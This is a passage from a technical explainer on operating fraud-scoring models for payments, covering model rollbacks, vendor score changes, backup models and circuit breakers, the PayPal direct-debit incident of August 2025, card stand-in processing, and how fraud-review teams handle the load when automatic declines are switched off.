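The processor should also keep the old model running in the background after launch. A familiar kind of attack raises declines in both models, while a faulty update raises them only in the new one. However, a new kind of fraud that only the new model recognises would look like a faulty update, and an automatic rollback would then turn off the better model. A milder response is to keep declining payments that both models would decline, and to use step-up authentication or manual review for those that only the new model would decline until the precision of those declines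 is known.

A rollback doesn't remove mistaken block-list entries. The company can find them only if it has recorded which model version made each decision.

### Updates by an outside vendor

A company that buys its fraud scores may get little warning of a change. *minFraud Release Notes* (2026), from the data provider MaxMind, describes a model update on 10 September 2024 that raised many low risk scores for internet addresses. The scores stayed below 1 out of 99, but MaxMind acknowledged that customers with very low thresholds might have noticed the change. Two days later, it released a correction that lowered most of the scores again.

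Vendors vary widely in how much notice they give of changes. In October 2024, MaxMind gave 13 days' notice of a change to its estimates of how many people share an internet address, and advised some customers to raise their thresholds by 1. In January 2026 it announced changes to network names a week after releasing them, and in March it gave one day's notice of changes to its location data. The security company Akamai gave about two weeks' notice of new risk levels in *The new standard for User Risk Levels* (2026). That change was retroactive, so customers needed their own copy of the old levels to compare before and after.

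A model update can change individual customers' scores even when the overall score distribution stays the same. The fraud-prevention company Kount (2026) told customers in January that a refreshed model for new accounts "does not affect your score distribution", but this doesn't rule out changes to individual scores. Sift warns that remapped scores may still change greatly for individuals and for groups such as users of one email provider, and that the model can't improve without such changes.

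Pinning a model, or staying on a fixed version, gives a customer time to test. Sift considered offering this but decided against it because customers would face constant small migrations and fall behind on recent fraud. Pinning the programming interface fixes the format of the answers but not necessarily the model behind them. A format change can also affect which payments are declined. When Stripe (2026) changed one of its scores from whole numbers to two decimal places, a rule that declined anything "above 74" could start declining a payment scoring 74.30.

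Without pinning, a company can send the vendor the same test payments every week and compare the resulting decisions at its own threshold. Most of the test payments should be near the threshold. The processor's update would change about six decisions in a random sample of 1,000 payments. If all the added declines came from the 30,000 payments just below the threshold, the update would change about 200 decisions in a sample of 1,000 from that group.

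Replay works less well when the vendor adds current data, such as the recent history of an IP address, because the score can change even if the model hasn't. One Kount tool avoids this by using the device, email and location data from the time of the original order, but it tests the customer's own rules, not a new version of Kount's model.

### Face matching after an update

An identity service that updates its face-matching software has to set a new threshold, because the old and new scores have no common scale. Slides by Patrick Grother of NIST give results for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. The false match rate here is the probability that photographs of two different people would be wrongly matched if the threshold were the score shown.

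| Algorithm | Score | False match rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 011 (2024) | 6803.72 | Below 0.0000005 | Strong match |
| Paravision 020 (2025) | 0.4118 | Below 0.0000005 | Strong match |
| Cogent A20A (2014) | 2521 | 0.48 | Failed match |
| NEC E20A (2014) | 0.562 | 0.002 | Failed match |

A score of 0.4118 is a strong match on Paravision's algorithm, but a higher score of 0.562 is not a strong match on NEC's. These algorithms come from different developers, so they don't show how much the scale changes between two versions from the same developer. But NIST evaluates new versions as separate algorithms. For example, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the developer ROC's new version, ROC_020, received its own error rates in March 2026. Versions can also differ greatly in accuracy. In a test of searches through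 large databases, NIST (2020) found that one NEC algorithm missed twenty times as many people as another, in exchange for much faster processing.

The service should therefore measure the new version's false match rate and choose a threshold that meets its limit, such as NIST's 1 in 10,000. By Berlin's formula, measuring that rate to within a quarter of its value takes about 640,000 independent comparisons between different people. The service then has to check how many genuine applicants fail at the new threshold.

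### When rollback is unsafe

Rollback is safe only if the old model still works. It may be out of date, particularly if the company replaced it because fraudsters had found a gap. The processor's faulty update costs €125,000 a day, as much as 1,250 approved frauds. If the new model catches more than 1,250 frauds a day from a new scheme that the old model would miss, rolling back costs more than keeping the faulty update. Raising the new model's threshold may well be cheaper than either.

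The old model's inputs may also have changed. Until March 2026, about half of the household internet addresses that served as proxies had a MaxMind user count of 2 or more. MaxMind then began to return 0 or 1 for them more often. After a rollback, a model trained on the earlier counts could score these addresses wrongly. Before rolling back, the company should run the old model on current inputs and compare the scores with those from the model's last normal week.

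A rollback may also not help if the model's inputs have changed. SentiLink, which sells identity-fraud scores, traced a shift in one partner's scores to a field that had become required. An older model version would have received the same changed data.

A face-matching update can also be hard to roll back because the software stores each enrolled face as a template, a list of numbers, and templates from different versions may not be comparable. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites a 2020 method by Shen and colleagues that trains a new model to produce templates compatible with the old ones. Without this compatibility, a service that rolls back can't recognise anyone who enrolled after the update, unless it kept their photographs or also created templates with the old version.

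## What decides when the scoring service or a data provider is down?

Rolling back to an old model doesn't help if the service that runs the models is down. The payment company can instead use a smaller backup model, apply a few fixed rules, leave the decision to another company in the payment chain, or let payments through without a score. The best choice depends on what has failed and how long the customer can wait.

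### Timeouts, retries and circuit breakers

A score that arrives after the processor has answered the merchant can't change that answer, so the processor has to treat a late score as a missing one. (It may still be of some use. If the late score is very high, the merchant can refund the payment before shipping the shoes.)

A timeout is the longest a program waits for a reply before it gives up, and a retry is another attempt at the same request. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the trade-off between the two with an example from Trustly, a company that lets customers pay merchants directly from their bank accounts. The fraud check has 300 milliseconds in total, so a timeout of 100 milliseconds allows one call and at most two retries. A timeout of 150 milliseconds would give a slow reply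 more time to arrive but leave room for only one retry.

Three attempts of 100 milliseconds also use up all the available time, leaving none for a backup model. The program could stop after two attempts and reserve the last 100 milliseconds for the backup. Or it could call the backup at the same time as the main model, so that a second score is ready if the first one doesn't arrive. Calling both models for every payment wastes computing power, so Polleti and colleagues suggest doing so only for some, such as large payments, where a missed fraud costs the most.

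Retries work well when timeouts are independent of each other. If 1% of calls time out, only one payment in a million will time out three times in a row. For the imaginary processor, that is one payment a day. But retries make an overload worse. When half of all attempts time out, each payment causes 1.75 attempts on average, so the service receives 75% more requests than usual. In a complete outage, it receives three times the usual number.

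Overload is a realistic problem for Trustly, whose requests jump during American football weekends. Its system therefore decides case by case whether to retry, based on the payment's details, the likelihood of another failure and the extra time needed. Polleti and colleagues don't give the rule, and they leave the choice of timeouts and retry limits to future research.

Retrying a fraud check is safer than retrying a payment because it moves no money, but it can distort the score. If the fraud system counts every request as a new purchase, a customer whose check needed three attempts may look like a thief testing a card. The processor should give all attempts the same payment number so that the fraud system counts them once.

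A circuit breaker is a software switch that stops calls to a failing service. As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means that everything is working:

1. **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts the failures.
2. **Open:** after too many failures, the breaker sends every payment straight to the fallback.
3. **Half-open:** after a pause, the breaker lets a few test calls through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

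The imaginary processor handles about 12 payments a second. If its breaker is set to open when half of the last 100 calls have failed, it will open within about five seconds of a complete outage. From then on, payments go to the fallback immediately instead of waiting 300 milliseconds, and the failing service gets a chance to recover.

Each data provider needs its own breaker. Suppose a bank that supplies account data for 1% of payments goes down. Only 1% of all data requests would fail, so a shared breaker would never open, and 10,000 payments a day would wait for the full time limit. If a larger provider failed, a shared breaker could open and cut off data from providers that were still working.

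A breaker reacts only to errors and delays. If a broken service promptly returns a score of zero for every payment, the breaker stays closed, so the processor also needs the data-quality checks described earlier.

### Trustly's backup models

Trustly's fraud models rely on open banking data, which is account information that banks share with other companies, usually with the customer's permission. Trustly connects to more than 99% of US financial institutions, and any of them can fail to deliver its data. The company has three levels of fallback:

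| What fails | What decides |
|---|---|
| A data provider | A model trained without that provider's group of data |
| The main model, briefly | The main model after a retry, or another available model |
| All model services | A small model inside the main application |

The first level replaces the main model even though that model is still running. A model can learn to cope with gaps in its data, but Polleti and colleagues argue that it is hard to predict how much accuracy it will lose in a real failure. A model that never used the missing data is unaffected by the failure, and the company can measure its accuracy in advance.

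The third level is a small model that does not depend on other servers. *Securing Pay by Bank* (Polleti, 2025) explains that Trustly's main application normally calls separate services that run the models. The small model is part of the application itself, so it works whenever the application does. It uses fewer inputs and therefore needs less memory.

The backup models are less accurate than the main one. Polleti and colleagues measure this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise a model's fraud flags are as it catches a larger share of the fraud. The biggest gap from the main model was about 9% for models without one data group and about 58% for the small built-in model.

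The paper doesn't say whether these losses are relative or in percentage points. If the main model had an area of 0.80, a relative loss would leave the built-in model with about 0.34, and a percentage-point loss would leave it with about 0.22. Both are far below the main model. The weakest of the other backups would still be close to the main model, at 0.73 or 0.71.

Polleti and colleagues report that less than 0.00001% of Trustly's volume, or under one payment in ten million, reaches the built-in model. They don't report how often the other backups decide, or how many frauds and wrong declines resulted. Those error counts can't be worked out from the area under the curve, because it covers all possible thresholds and a company uses only one.

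Each backup needs its own threshold because its scores have a different distribution, just as an updated model's do. For the imaginary processor, the break-even precision is still 20% because the costs of a mistake haven't changed. But a weaker model will usually find fewer payments that are at least 20% likely to be fraudulent, so it should usually decline fewer.

### How many backup models are enough?

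Any combination of N data groups may be available, which gives 2^N combinations, including the one where all the groups are available and the one where none are. A company that wants a specially trained model for every partial failure therefore needs 2^N − 2 backups. For three groups, A, B and C, the six backups use A, B, C, AB, AC and BC.

Polleti and colleagues give the maximum as N! (N factorial), which is also six for three groups. The two formulas agree for two or three groups but not for larger numbers. Four groups need 14 backups, while N! gives 24, and ten groups need 1,022, while N! gives about 3.6 million.

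Even 1,022 models are too many to maintain. The minimum is N models that each use a single group, because at least one group still works in any partial failure. This reduces maintenance but makes decisions less accurate, because if one of four groups fails, the company decides using only one of the three that still work.

Trustly instead trains backup models that each leave out one group. If four groups fail independently, each 0.1% of the time, four such models would cover more than 99.8% of failures. Two or more groups would be missing for only about six of the processor's million daily payments, and the built-in model could decide those. This estimate would be far too optimistic if several groups came from the same bank or ran on the same cloud service, because they would fail together. The company should treat such groups as one.

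Some backups may also be redundant. If a model that uses only C performs as well as one that uses B and C, Polleti and colleagues recommend keeping only the C model. The company has to choose how large a difference in performance it will ignore.

### Approving payments without a score

If no backup model exists, a processor can let the payment continue unscored. At Stripe, an error may occasionally cause Radar's risk evaluation to fail, and Stripe then reports the payment's risk level as "unknown". In the sample record in Stripe's documentation, the card network has approved such a payment and its status is "authorized". This is one example, so Stripe may handle other failures differently.

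Without the label, the unscored payment would look like one that Radar had rated as safe. Stripe uses a separate label, "not assessed", for cases such as a merchant opting out of fraud scoring. Merchants can search for payments by risk level to find the unknown ones and check them before sending the goods. They have good reason to, because Stripe's terms make them responsible for the payments they accept, including fraudulent ones.

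The next table adds two backup models to the earlier example of a one-hour outage. Their error rates are invented, and the table counts only approved frauds that the main model would have caught.

| What decides | Approved frauds | Wrong declines | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, if there were no outage | 0 | 83 | €2,100 |
| Model trained without the failed data | 33 | 100 | €5,800 |
| Small built-in model | 133 | 100 | €15,800 |
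| Nothing, approve every payment | 333 | 0 | €33,300 |
| Nothing, refuse every payment | 0 | 41,300 | €1,030,000 |

The built-in model saves €17,500 compared with approving everything, far less than the €1 million difference between approving and refusing everything. With ten hours of outages a year, it would save €175,000, which may or may not pay for its development and upkeep.

A backup is worth more if fraudsters notice the outage and send more fraud. With ten times as much fraud, approving everything would cost €333,000 and using the built-in model about €136,000. Refusing everything would become the cheaper option only if fraud increased about thirtyfold.

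Simple rules can also limit the damage. The processor could hold large purchases by new customers until the scoring service is back, and approve the rest. The merchant can wait an hour to ship a laptop, but a hold would be much more disruptive for a download or a gift card code.

### The PayPal incident of August 2025

In August 2025, German banks blocked PayPal's direct debits, which collect money owed to PayPal from customers' bank accounts. The banks reportedly did this because PayPal's fraud filter had failed and the company had kept submitting debits without it. The parties involved confirmed only some of these details.

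The German savings banks' association, DSGV, confirmed unauthorised direct debits from PayPal against various banks, according to the BBC's *European banks hit by rogue PayPal payments worth 'billions'*. It said the incidents had significantly affected payments across Europe, especially in Germany. stol.it's *Panne bei PayPal*, citing the news agency dpa, reports that savings bank customers felt the effects for several hours on the Monday. PayPal transactions at the savings banks were back to normal by Tuesday morning.

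PayPal confirmed a "temporary service interruption" that affected certain transactions of its partner banks, and said it had quickly found the cause. It later blamed a "human programming error" that took effect with an update, according to heise online's *Paypal disruptions*.

The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that the filter had apparently failed completely or mostly. Three outlets that cite the newspaper differ on the timing. Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*, which carries a Reuters report, and stol.it put the failure late in the previous week, while the BBC puts it on Monday.

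The amount blocked is also uncertain. Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that banks had blocked more than €10 billion but didn't specify its sources. An anonymous banking source told Reuters that the figure was between hundreds of millions and billions of euros. Either total would include legitimate debits, so it doesn't show how much fraud there was.

Bayerische Landesbank, Hessische Landesbank (Helaba) and DZ Bank were reportedly among the banks that stopped the debits, according to TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions*. If the press accounts are right, PayPal's system failed open and the banks then failed closed. The banks' response protected customers from unauthorised debits but also stopped payments they had agreed to.

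In *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026), the accounting consultancy KPMG tried to explain why the banks didn't react sooner. The paper doesn't name PayPal, but its description closely matches the incident. It says the filters were inactive from Friday evening to Monday morning, and that implausible debits reached the banks, some for several hundred million euros.

According to KPMG, the banks' monitoring mainly flagged unusual amounts or behaviour by individual customers and wasn't set up to detect masses of faulty debits from one large sender. Many systems also processed payments in batches on working days, and usually nobody examined their alerts at the weekend. KPMG recommends adding warning signs such as an unusual jump in volume from one sender, extreme amounts in retail debits and repeated errors in customers' authorisations.

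KPMG cites no sources for these details, and some of them conflict with other accounts. It says that the full scale became visible only on Monday evening and the banks couldn't analyse it until Tuesday morning, by which time the savings banks' PayPal transactions were already running normally again. It also reports no signs of human error, although PayPal had already blamed human error. Its explanation of the banks' blind spot is plausible but is one consultancy's interpretation. Its description of how fraudsters might have discovered the outage with a test transfer is explicitly a scenario.

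The effects outlasted the outage. Citing the magazine Focus, heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect* reports that the retailer Otto suspended PayPal payments. The bank Helaba checked individual payments by hand to avoid booking them twice. Luxembourg's financial regulator, which is responsible for PayPal in Europe, saw no major disruption that required it to intervene.

Some customers' PayPal accounts showed a shortfall because their banks had rejected the debits. PayPal said the problems affected less than 5% of its German customers, which could mean up to 1.5 million people. It credited affected customers with €10 each, which heise online estimated would cost up to €15 million in total.

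PayPal's finance chief said on the company's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that the disruption had reduced growth in transaction margin, excluding interest on customer balances, by 1.5 percentage points. Most of the reduction came from provisions for transaction losses. PayPal expected a total transaction margin of about $15.5 billion for the year, so 1.5 points of one quarter's growth is very roughly $50 million. That is about half a percent of the €10 billion that the banks reportedly blocked, though it excludes losses borne by merchants and banks.

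The earlier argument for failing open at a shop checkout doesn't apply to these debits, because nobody waits at a screen for a direct debit. A company can often hold its debits for a few hours while it repairs the filter, but it first has to know that the filter is down. As one safeguard, the filter can mark every debit it checks, and a separate program can hold any batch that contains unmarked debits, even if the filter has raised no alarm.

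### Stand-in processing by the card network

If the customer's bank doesn't answer a card authorisation request in time, the card network can approve or decline the payment on the bank's behalf, which is called stand-in processing. Traditionally, the network follows fixed rules that largely reflect limits the bank has chosen in advance. For example, a bank might allow three purchases a day of up to €100 each and have the network decline any card the bank has listed as stolen.

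The network typically doesn't have the customer's current balance, so it may approve a purchase that the customer can't pay for. Afterwards, it sends the bank a record of its decisions, and the bank updates the accounts. The bank generally bears the losses from approvals within the limits it set.

Like a fraud threshold, the limits trade wrong declines against fraud losses. Suppose a bank has 10,000 purchases during an outage, nearly all of them legitimate, and 30% are above €100. A €100 limit causes about 3,000 wrong declines, which cost €75,000 at €25 each. If only 3% of purchases are above €500, a €500 limit reduces that cost to about €7,500 but lets a thief spend five times as much per purchase. Either limit treats a family's usual €150 grocery shop the same as a stranger's first €150 purchase with the same card.

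In 2020, Visa announced a version that uses deep learning to make this distinction. The model is trained on past transactions to predict what the customer's bank would have decided. Visa, which sells the service, says this should allow more of a customer's normal purchases than fixed limits do.

Agreement with the bank is also a weak measure of quality. If a bank normally approves 95% of purchases, a system that approved everything would agree with it 95% of the time without stopping any fraud. A model that copies the bank perfectly will also copy its false declines. To evaluate stand-in decisions, a bank should look separately at the purchases it would have declined, and use later disputes to check the ones the network approved.

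Stand-in processing also affects companies earlier in the chain. When the imaginary processor suspends its automatic declines, it relies partly on the customer's bank to catch fraud. If the bank is down too, the network's rules may be the only check on the payment. If the processor's payment data show which approvals came from the network, it can track them and hold the riskiest of those orders.

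### When the bank can't authenticate the customer

A step-up can fail for a similar reason. In a 3D Secure check, the merchant's request goes to a server that the customer's bank runs or outsources to another company. If this server doesn't respond, the card network can issue a substitute proof, which shows that the merchant attempted the check but not that the customer passed it.

Visa marks a successful check with the code 05 and an attempt with the code 06. Both usually shift liability for fraud to the customer's bank, although there are exceptions. The bank therefore tends to bear the loss when its own authentication server fails. It receives the code with the payment request and can still decline the payment if its authorisation system is working.

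An attempted check can be nearly as good for the merchant as a successful one, because the bank bears the loss in both cases. But it is much worse when step-up replaces automatic declines, because a processor that treats code 06 as a pass will approve fraudsters and honest customers alike whenever the bank's server is down.

This would also distort the processor's estimate of wrong declines. In the earlier example, 18% of would-be declines passed the step-up, which implied that 20% of the customers were honest. If the bank's server doesn't respond to a tenth of the checks and the processor counts those as passes, the pass rate rises to about 26% and the same formula gives an honest share of about 33%, although the customers haven't changed. The processor should count attempts separately and send the riskiest ones to a hold or review.

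### The case against backups that rarely run

Engineers at Amazon have argued against relying on fallback paths that run only during a failure. Such a path may contain faults that nobody notices for months. It is hard to test because engineers can't easily recreate all the conditions of a real outage. It may also make the outage worse, for example by sending all traffic to a database that normally handles only a small part of it.

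Trustly's built-in model is clearly open to this criticism, because it decides fewer than one payment in ten million. At that rate, the imaginary processor would use such a model at most once every ten days on average. In practice, it might go a year without using the model and then need it for 40,000 payments in an hour. If someone had renamed one of the model's inputs during that year, the processor would discover the problem only during the outage.

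Suppose the fault makes the built-in model decline a random 5% of payments and catch almost no fraud. In one hour, it would refuse about 2,080 customers at a cost of €52,000. Fraud would add roughly €33,000, for a total of €85,000, compared with €33,300 for approving everything. If the chance of such a fault is above about one in four, the processor is better off without the backup.

Even without a backup, the processor still has to approve or refuse transactions when the scoring service is down, and either choice is itself a fallback. Amazon's engineers prefer to improve the main system, or to keep the backup in constant use so that an outage only changes how much traffic it receives.

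A payment company can do this by keeping the backup model in a permanent shadow run, like the one described earlier for new models. This requires only computing power, and not much for a small model, and it should reveal most faults like the renamed input.

To test whether the application acts on the backup's answer, the backup has to decide some real payments, which it doesn't do in a shadow run. At the error rates in the table, if it decided 0.1% of the processor's traffic, its additional errors would cost about €330 a day, or €120,000 a year. That is most of the €175,000 it saves in ten hours of outages. A share of 0.01%, or 100 payments a day, would cost only about €33 a day. That is too few payments to measure the model's precision but enough to show that the path works. Checking that the path can handle full traffic still requires a load test or a planned drill.

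Using the backup constantly also doesn't help if it can fail for the same reason as the main system. KPMG recommends duplicating critical controls so that a second system takes over when the first fails. If PayPal's problem was a programming error in an update, as PayPal said, a duplicate with the same update would have had the same error. A company should therefore update the backup only after the new version has proved reliable on the main system, and run the backup on separate servers where possible.

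## Who decides while auto-decline is off, and can they keep up?

If neither the main model nor a backup is good enough to decline payments, a human review team of ordinary size can take over only some of the decisions. The imaginary processor auto-declines 10,000 payments a day, and at six minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,000 analyst-hours. Twenty analysts working seven hours each have 140 hours, enough for 1,400 payments, or 14%. The other 8,600 get whatever default treatment the processor has chosen for unreviewed payments.

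The processor would need about 143 analysts to review every doubtful payment, but twenty could handle a short fault. One hour without auto-decline produces about 417 doubtful payments, which twenty analysts could clear in just over two hours if the processor put the payments on hold. In a longer fault, a hold only delays the problem, because the backlog grows by 8,600 payments a day.

A company that already reviews many payments can absorb the extra work more easily. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an online retailer that auto-approved 82.1% of its transactions, auto-declined 3.2% and sent most of the rest to fraud analysts. Suspending auto-decline would have lengthened the retailer's review queue by roughly a fifth, which overtime might cover.

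### Choosing the default

The processor can approve the 8,600 unreviewed payments, decline them, or ask the customers for a step-up. The table shows the results of each choice at different fraud rates. It reuses the invented pass rates from the section on counting wrong declines, where 70% of honest customers and 5% of fraudsters pass the step-up.

| Fraudulent share | Approve all | Decline all | Step-up for all |
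|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | €688,000 | €43,000 | €47,300 |
| 50% | €430,000 | €107,500 | €53,750 |
| 10% | €86,000 | €193,500 | €62,350 |

Step-up is the cheapest default if between about 7% and 78% of the payments are fraudulent. It is also the safest choice if the processor doesn't know the share, which is often why it switched off auto-decline. In the table, step-up costs at most €62,350, compared with €193,500 for declining and €688,000 for approving.

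The processor should therefore offer the step-up first and keep its reviewers for payments where a step-up is impossible, such as those made with cards that don't support 3D Secure. If 86% of the 10,000 customers can be asked for a step-up, the twenty analysts have just enough time to review the other 1,400.

### Brazil's 30-minute hold

In Brazil, regulation sets how long reviewers have to decide on a suspicious payment and what happens if they don't. The country's instant-payment system, Pix, carried about 5.9 billion transfers a month in 2025. A transfer takes seconds and the sender's bank can't reverse it, but the bank may hold a suspicious one for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 minutes at night. If the bank hasn't refused the transfer by then, the money goes out.

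*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for testing how a small review team copes with this deadline. Missing it is expensive, because Brazil's official recovery process returned only about 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims in 2025. In one case from the central bank's training material, the accounts that first received the stolen money passed it on within two to four minutes, and the criminals moved R$863,000 through four layers of accounts in under five hours.

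The simulator has 1.08 million accounts, which make about 36 million transfers in 30 days. A fraud model scores each transfer, and a policy decides whether to let it through, hold it for review or refuse it. Zeimarani and colleagues compared four main policies:

- **Pass all** lets every transfer through.
- **Budget threshold** holds transfers above a score cutoff, up to an hourly limit.
- **Threshold plus block** holds transfers above one cutoff and refuses those above a higher one without review.
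- **Capacity-aware** holds transfers above a cutoff that rises as the queue gets longer.

The table shows the share of victims' money permanently lost under each policy. In the first two columns, the number of analysts on duty rises and falls with the number of transfers over the day. In the last column, the same six-analyst team's hours are spread evenly across the day.

| Policy | Six analysts | Three analysts | Six analysts, hours spread evenly |
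|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all | 78.5% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| Budget threshold | 40.8% | 52.7% | 43.4% |
| Threshold plus block | 12.1% | 32.0% | 27.1% |
| Capacity-aware | 22.1% | 31.4% | 26.7% |

### Staffing hours and team size

Under threshold plus block, 52% of the held transfers expired without a decision when the analysts' hours were spread evenly. With the same model and the same total hours, only 2% expired when staffing followed the arrival pattern.

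A smaller example shows why the effect is so large. Suppose 1,400 payments a day need review, and 70% of them arrive between 4 pm and midnight, or about 122 an hour. A team with 140 analyst hours spread evenly over the day can review only 58 payments an hour, so it misses more than half of the evening's payments. During the rest of the day, about 26 arrive each hour, and the analysts are idle more than half the time.

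With six analysts, threshold plus block beat the capacity-aware policy by 10 percentage points because it refused the highest-scoring transfers at once, which left the analysts more time for doubtful ones. With three analysts, this advantage disappeared. Its fixed cutoff kept sending the team more transfers than it could review, and 77% expired. The capacity-aware policy held fewer transfers, and only 12% of those expired. Across the same 20 simulated worlds, halving the team shifted the gap between the policies by 10.6 points in favour of the capacity-aware policy (95% interval 8.7 to 12.4).

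The totals make the fixed policy look too good because the simulation applies each policy to every bank in the country, so money missed at the victim's transfer can still be stopped when the criminals try to move it on. At the victim's own transfer, the three-analyst team saved 40% under the capacity-aware policy and 24% under the fixed one. These figures are more relevant to a bank that adopts such a policy on its own.

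Zeimarani and colleagues also tried teams of four and five analysts. With four, the capacity-aware policy seemed clearly better, by 4.6 points. They then set criteria for confirming this result and repeated the test in ten other simulated worlds. The difference shrank to 1.7 points, with an interval that included zero, so they reported the reversal as unconfirmed. The results support using a queue-aware policy when staff are short, but don't identify the team size at which a company should switch.

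The team also missed more alerts than the loss of staff would suggest. The alerts were meant to keep about five analysts busy, so a team of four should have missed roughly a fifth of them, but it missed 59% under threshold plus block. This is probably because the analysts took the oldest transfers first. In a long queue, the oldest transfer is always close to its deadline, so the hold may run out while the analyst is still reading. An overloaded team can avoid this by skipping transfers that it can't finish in time.

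A surge in fraud has a similar effect to a shortage of staff. When the simulated fraud rate rose to five times normal and the team stayed at six, every policy stopped only 9% to 16% of victims' money before it left their accounts.

### When too many payments get the top score

The policies failed differently when Zeimarani and colleagues made the fraud model less accurate by adding random noise to its scores. The noise pushed many scores up to the maximum, where no cutoff can separate them.

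The capacity-aware policy was supposed to raise its cutoff as the queue grew, but the cutoff couldn't go above 0.999. At an AUC of 0.87, so many transfers scored above that limit that the policy held far more than the team could review. About 99% of the held transfers expired, and the policy stopped at most 0.5% of the victims' money before it left their accounts.

Threshold plus block failed later, but did much more damage to honest customers. At an AUC of 0.70, its cutoff for refusals had reached the highest possible score, so it refused every transfer with that score. It refused about 423,000 legitimate transfers in 20 days, compared with about 400 under the original model. The fraud losses plus the estimated harm from these refusals came to 7.8 times the money that the victims stood to lose.

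A version of the capacity-aware policy that held a certain top percentage of transfers by score, instead of every transfer above a cutoff, still worked at an AUC of 0.82 but failed at 0.70. According to Zeimarani and colleagues, the best policy at 0.70 was to do nothing. In their results, however, the ordinary capacity-aware policy did slightly better, with a total cost of 75% of the money at stake compared with 78% for doing nothing. Nearly all the transfers it held expired, so in practice it differed little from doing nothing.

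This matters for a fallback mode because a faulty model may well bunch its scores at the top of the range. A company can protect itself by limiting how many payments its system holds and refuses each hour. The budget-threshold policy, which limited only holds, lost at most 29 percentage points more of the victims' money under the noisy models than under the original one.

### What the simulation assumes about analysts

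All these results depend on the analysts' speed and accuracy, which Zeimarani and colleagues assumed because they had no public source for either. In their simulation, half the reviews take less than six minutes, but some take much longer, so the average is about 7.2 minutes. At that average, the processor's twenty analysts would clear about 1,170 payments a day instead of 1,400.

Analysts are assumed to stop 85% of the transfers that a thief makes from a stolen account, where an unfamiliar device can reveal the fraud, and 55% of those that scam victims make themselves. Given the simulated mix of frauds, analysts let through nearly four in ten of the fraudulent transfers they review. They also refuse 3% of the legitimate ones.

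Even at this low error rate, the analysts caused most of the wrong refusals. With six analysts, threshold plus block wrongly refused about 404 transfers in 20 days. Analysts made 361 of these refusals, and the automatic rule made 43. Switching off automatic refusals therefore doesn't end false declines if reviewers can also refuse payments.

The simulator also failed to reproduce the recovery rate for February to April 2026, though it closely matched the 2025 rate. Its fraud model is synthetic, and the criminals' accounts in it are easier to recognise than real criminals' accounts. The simulator is more useful for comparing policies under the same conditions than for predicting how much money a bank would save.

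### Which analyst should get which case?

Analysts differ, so matching cases to analysts may reduce errors. Research on learning to defer studies systems that learn when to pass a decision to a human, and to whom. Leitão and colleagues point out that the early methods ignored workload. If one analyst was better than everyone else at everything, these methods would send that person every case.

Alves and colleagues developed a method called DeCCaF that respects each analyst's limit:

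1. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent.
2. Another model learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly.
3. A program distributes a whole batch of cases at once so that the expected cost of errors is as low as possible and each analyst gets the planned number of cases.

Suppose Anna has a 95% chance of judging either of two cases correctly. Ben has a 90% chance on the first and a 60% chance on the second, and each has time for only one. A system that assigns the cases one by one gives the first to Anna, because she is better at it, and leaves Ben with the second, harder case. DeCCaF gives the first case to Ben and the second to Anna, which raises the expected number of correct decisions from 1.55 to 1.85.

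Alves and colleagues tested the method on synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of which were fraudulent. Because no large public data set records the decisions of several fraud analysts, they simulated teams of nine. Each simulated analyst made more mistakes on some kinds of application than on others.

DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It was significantly better than a competing method in five of six scenarios, and the sixth comparison was inconclusive. Compared with assigning cases at random, it saved between about 1% and 19%. In the tests, the model had to decide roughly as many cases as each analyst, about a tenth of the total, though a real company would normally let software decide many more.

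An earlier test with a larger simulated team was less encouraging. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) created 50 synthetic analysts and varied the batch size, the share of cases sent to them and the number of absent staff. The model alone produced an error cost of 918 on the paper's scale. Sending doubtful cases to randomly chosen analysts reduced this to between 746 and 768. Two methods designed to predict each analyst's errors did slightly worse, at 765 to 790.

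Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts were good at catching them. Prediction did help when all the analysts followed simple patterns, such as relying on just a few pieces of information. Real analysts may be as hard to predict as the mixed team.

Random assignment is therefore a reasonable start when analysts suddenly have to take over. DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, and a company that has just called in temporary staff has no such records for them. The analysts on duty may also have little experience with the payments they now receive. At the online retailer, they normally reviewed payments with scores between 500 and 617 out of 1,000, because the system declined those with higher scores. A company can prepare by regularly sending its analysts a small sample of the payments it would otherwise decline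 automatically.

A company that matches cases to analysts has to change how it evaluates the analysts. Alves and colleagues warn that the best analysts may receive the hardest cases, which makes their results look worse. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst randomly chosen cases, which also provides new data for the model.

### How accurate are real fraud analysts?

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested three professional fraud analysts on real transactions from the online retailer. The analysts saw either the transaction data alone, the data and the model's score, or the data, the score and an explanation of the score.

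They were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the data. With the score, they decided faster but much less accurately. Adding an explanation recovered only some of the lost accuracy. The drop in accuracy may reflect automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's answer instead of checking the evidence.

However, half of the transactions in this test were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the retailer's real review queue. A score that is useful in the normal queue may mislead people in the test's artificial mix. The test also counted every error equally, whether the order was worth $20 or $2,000.

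Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new transactions. They used the real fraud rate, tested 500 transactions in each condition and let the analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. Their conclusions about scores and explanations were very different from those of the 2021 study, and they found no evidence that explanations added anything useful. The 2021 result is therefore a reason to test for automation bias, but it doesn't prove that showing a score always makes analysts perform worse.

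The second experiment measured the money lost through errors. For an order worth v, a missed fraud costs αv, where α covers the goods, the fees and any long-term effects. A wrong decline costs

v × (β + δλ),

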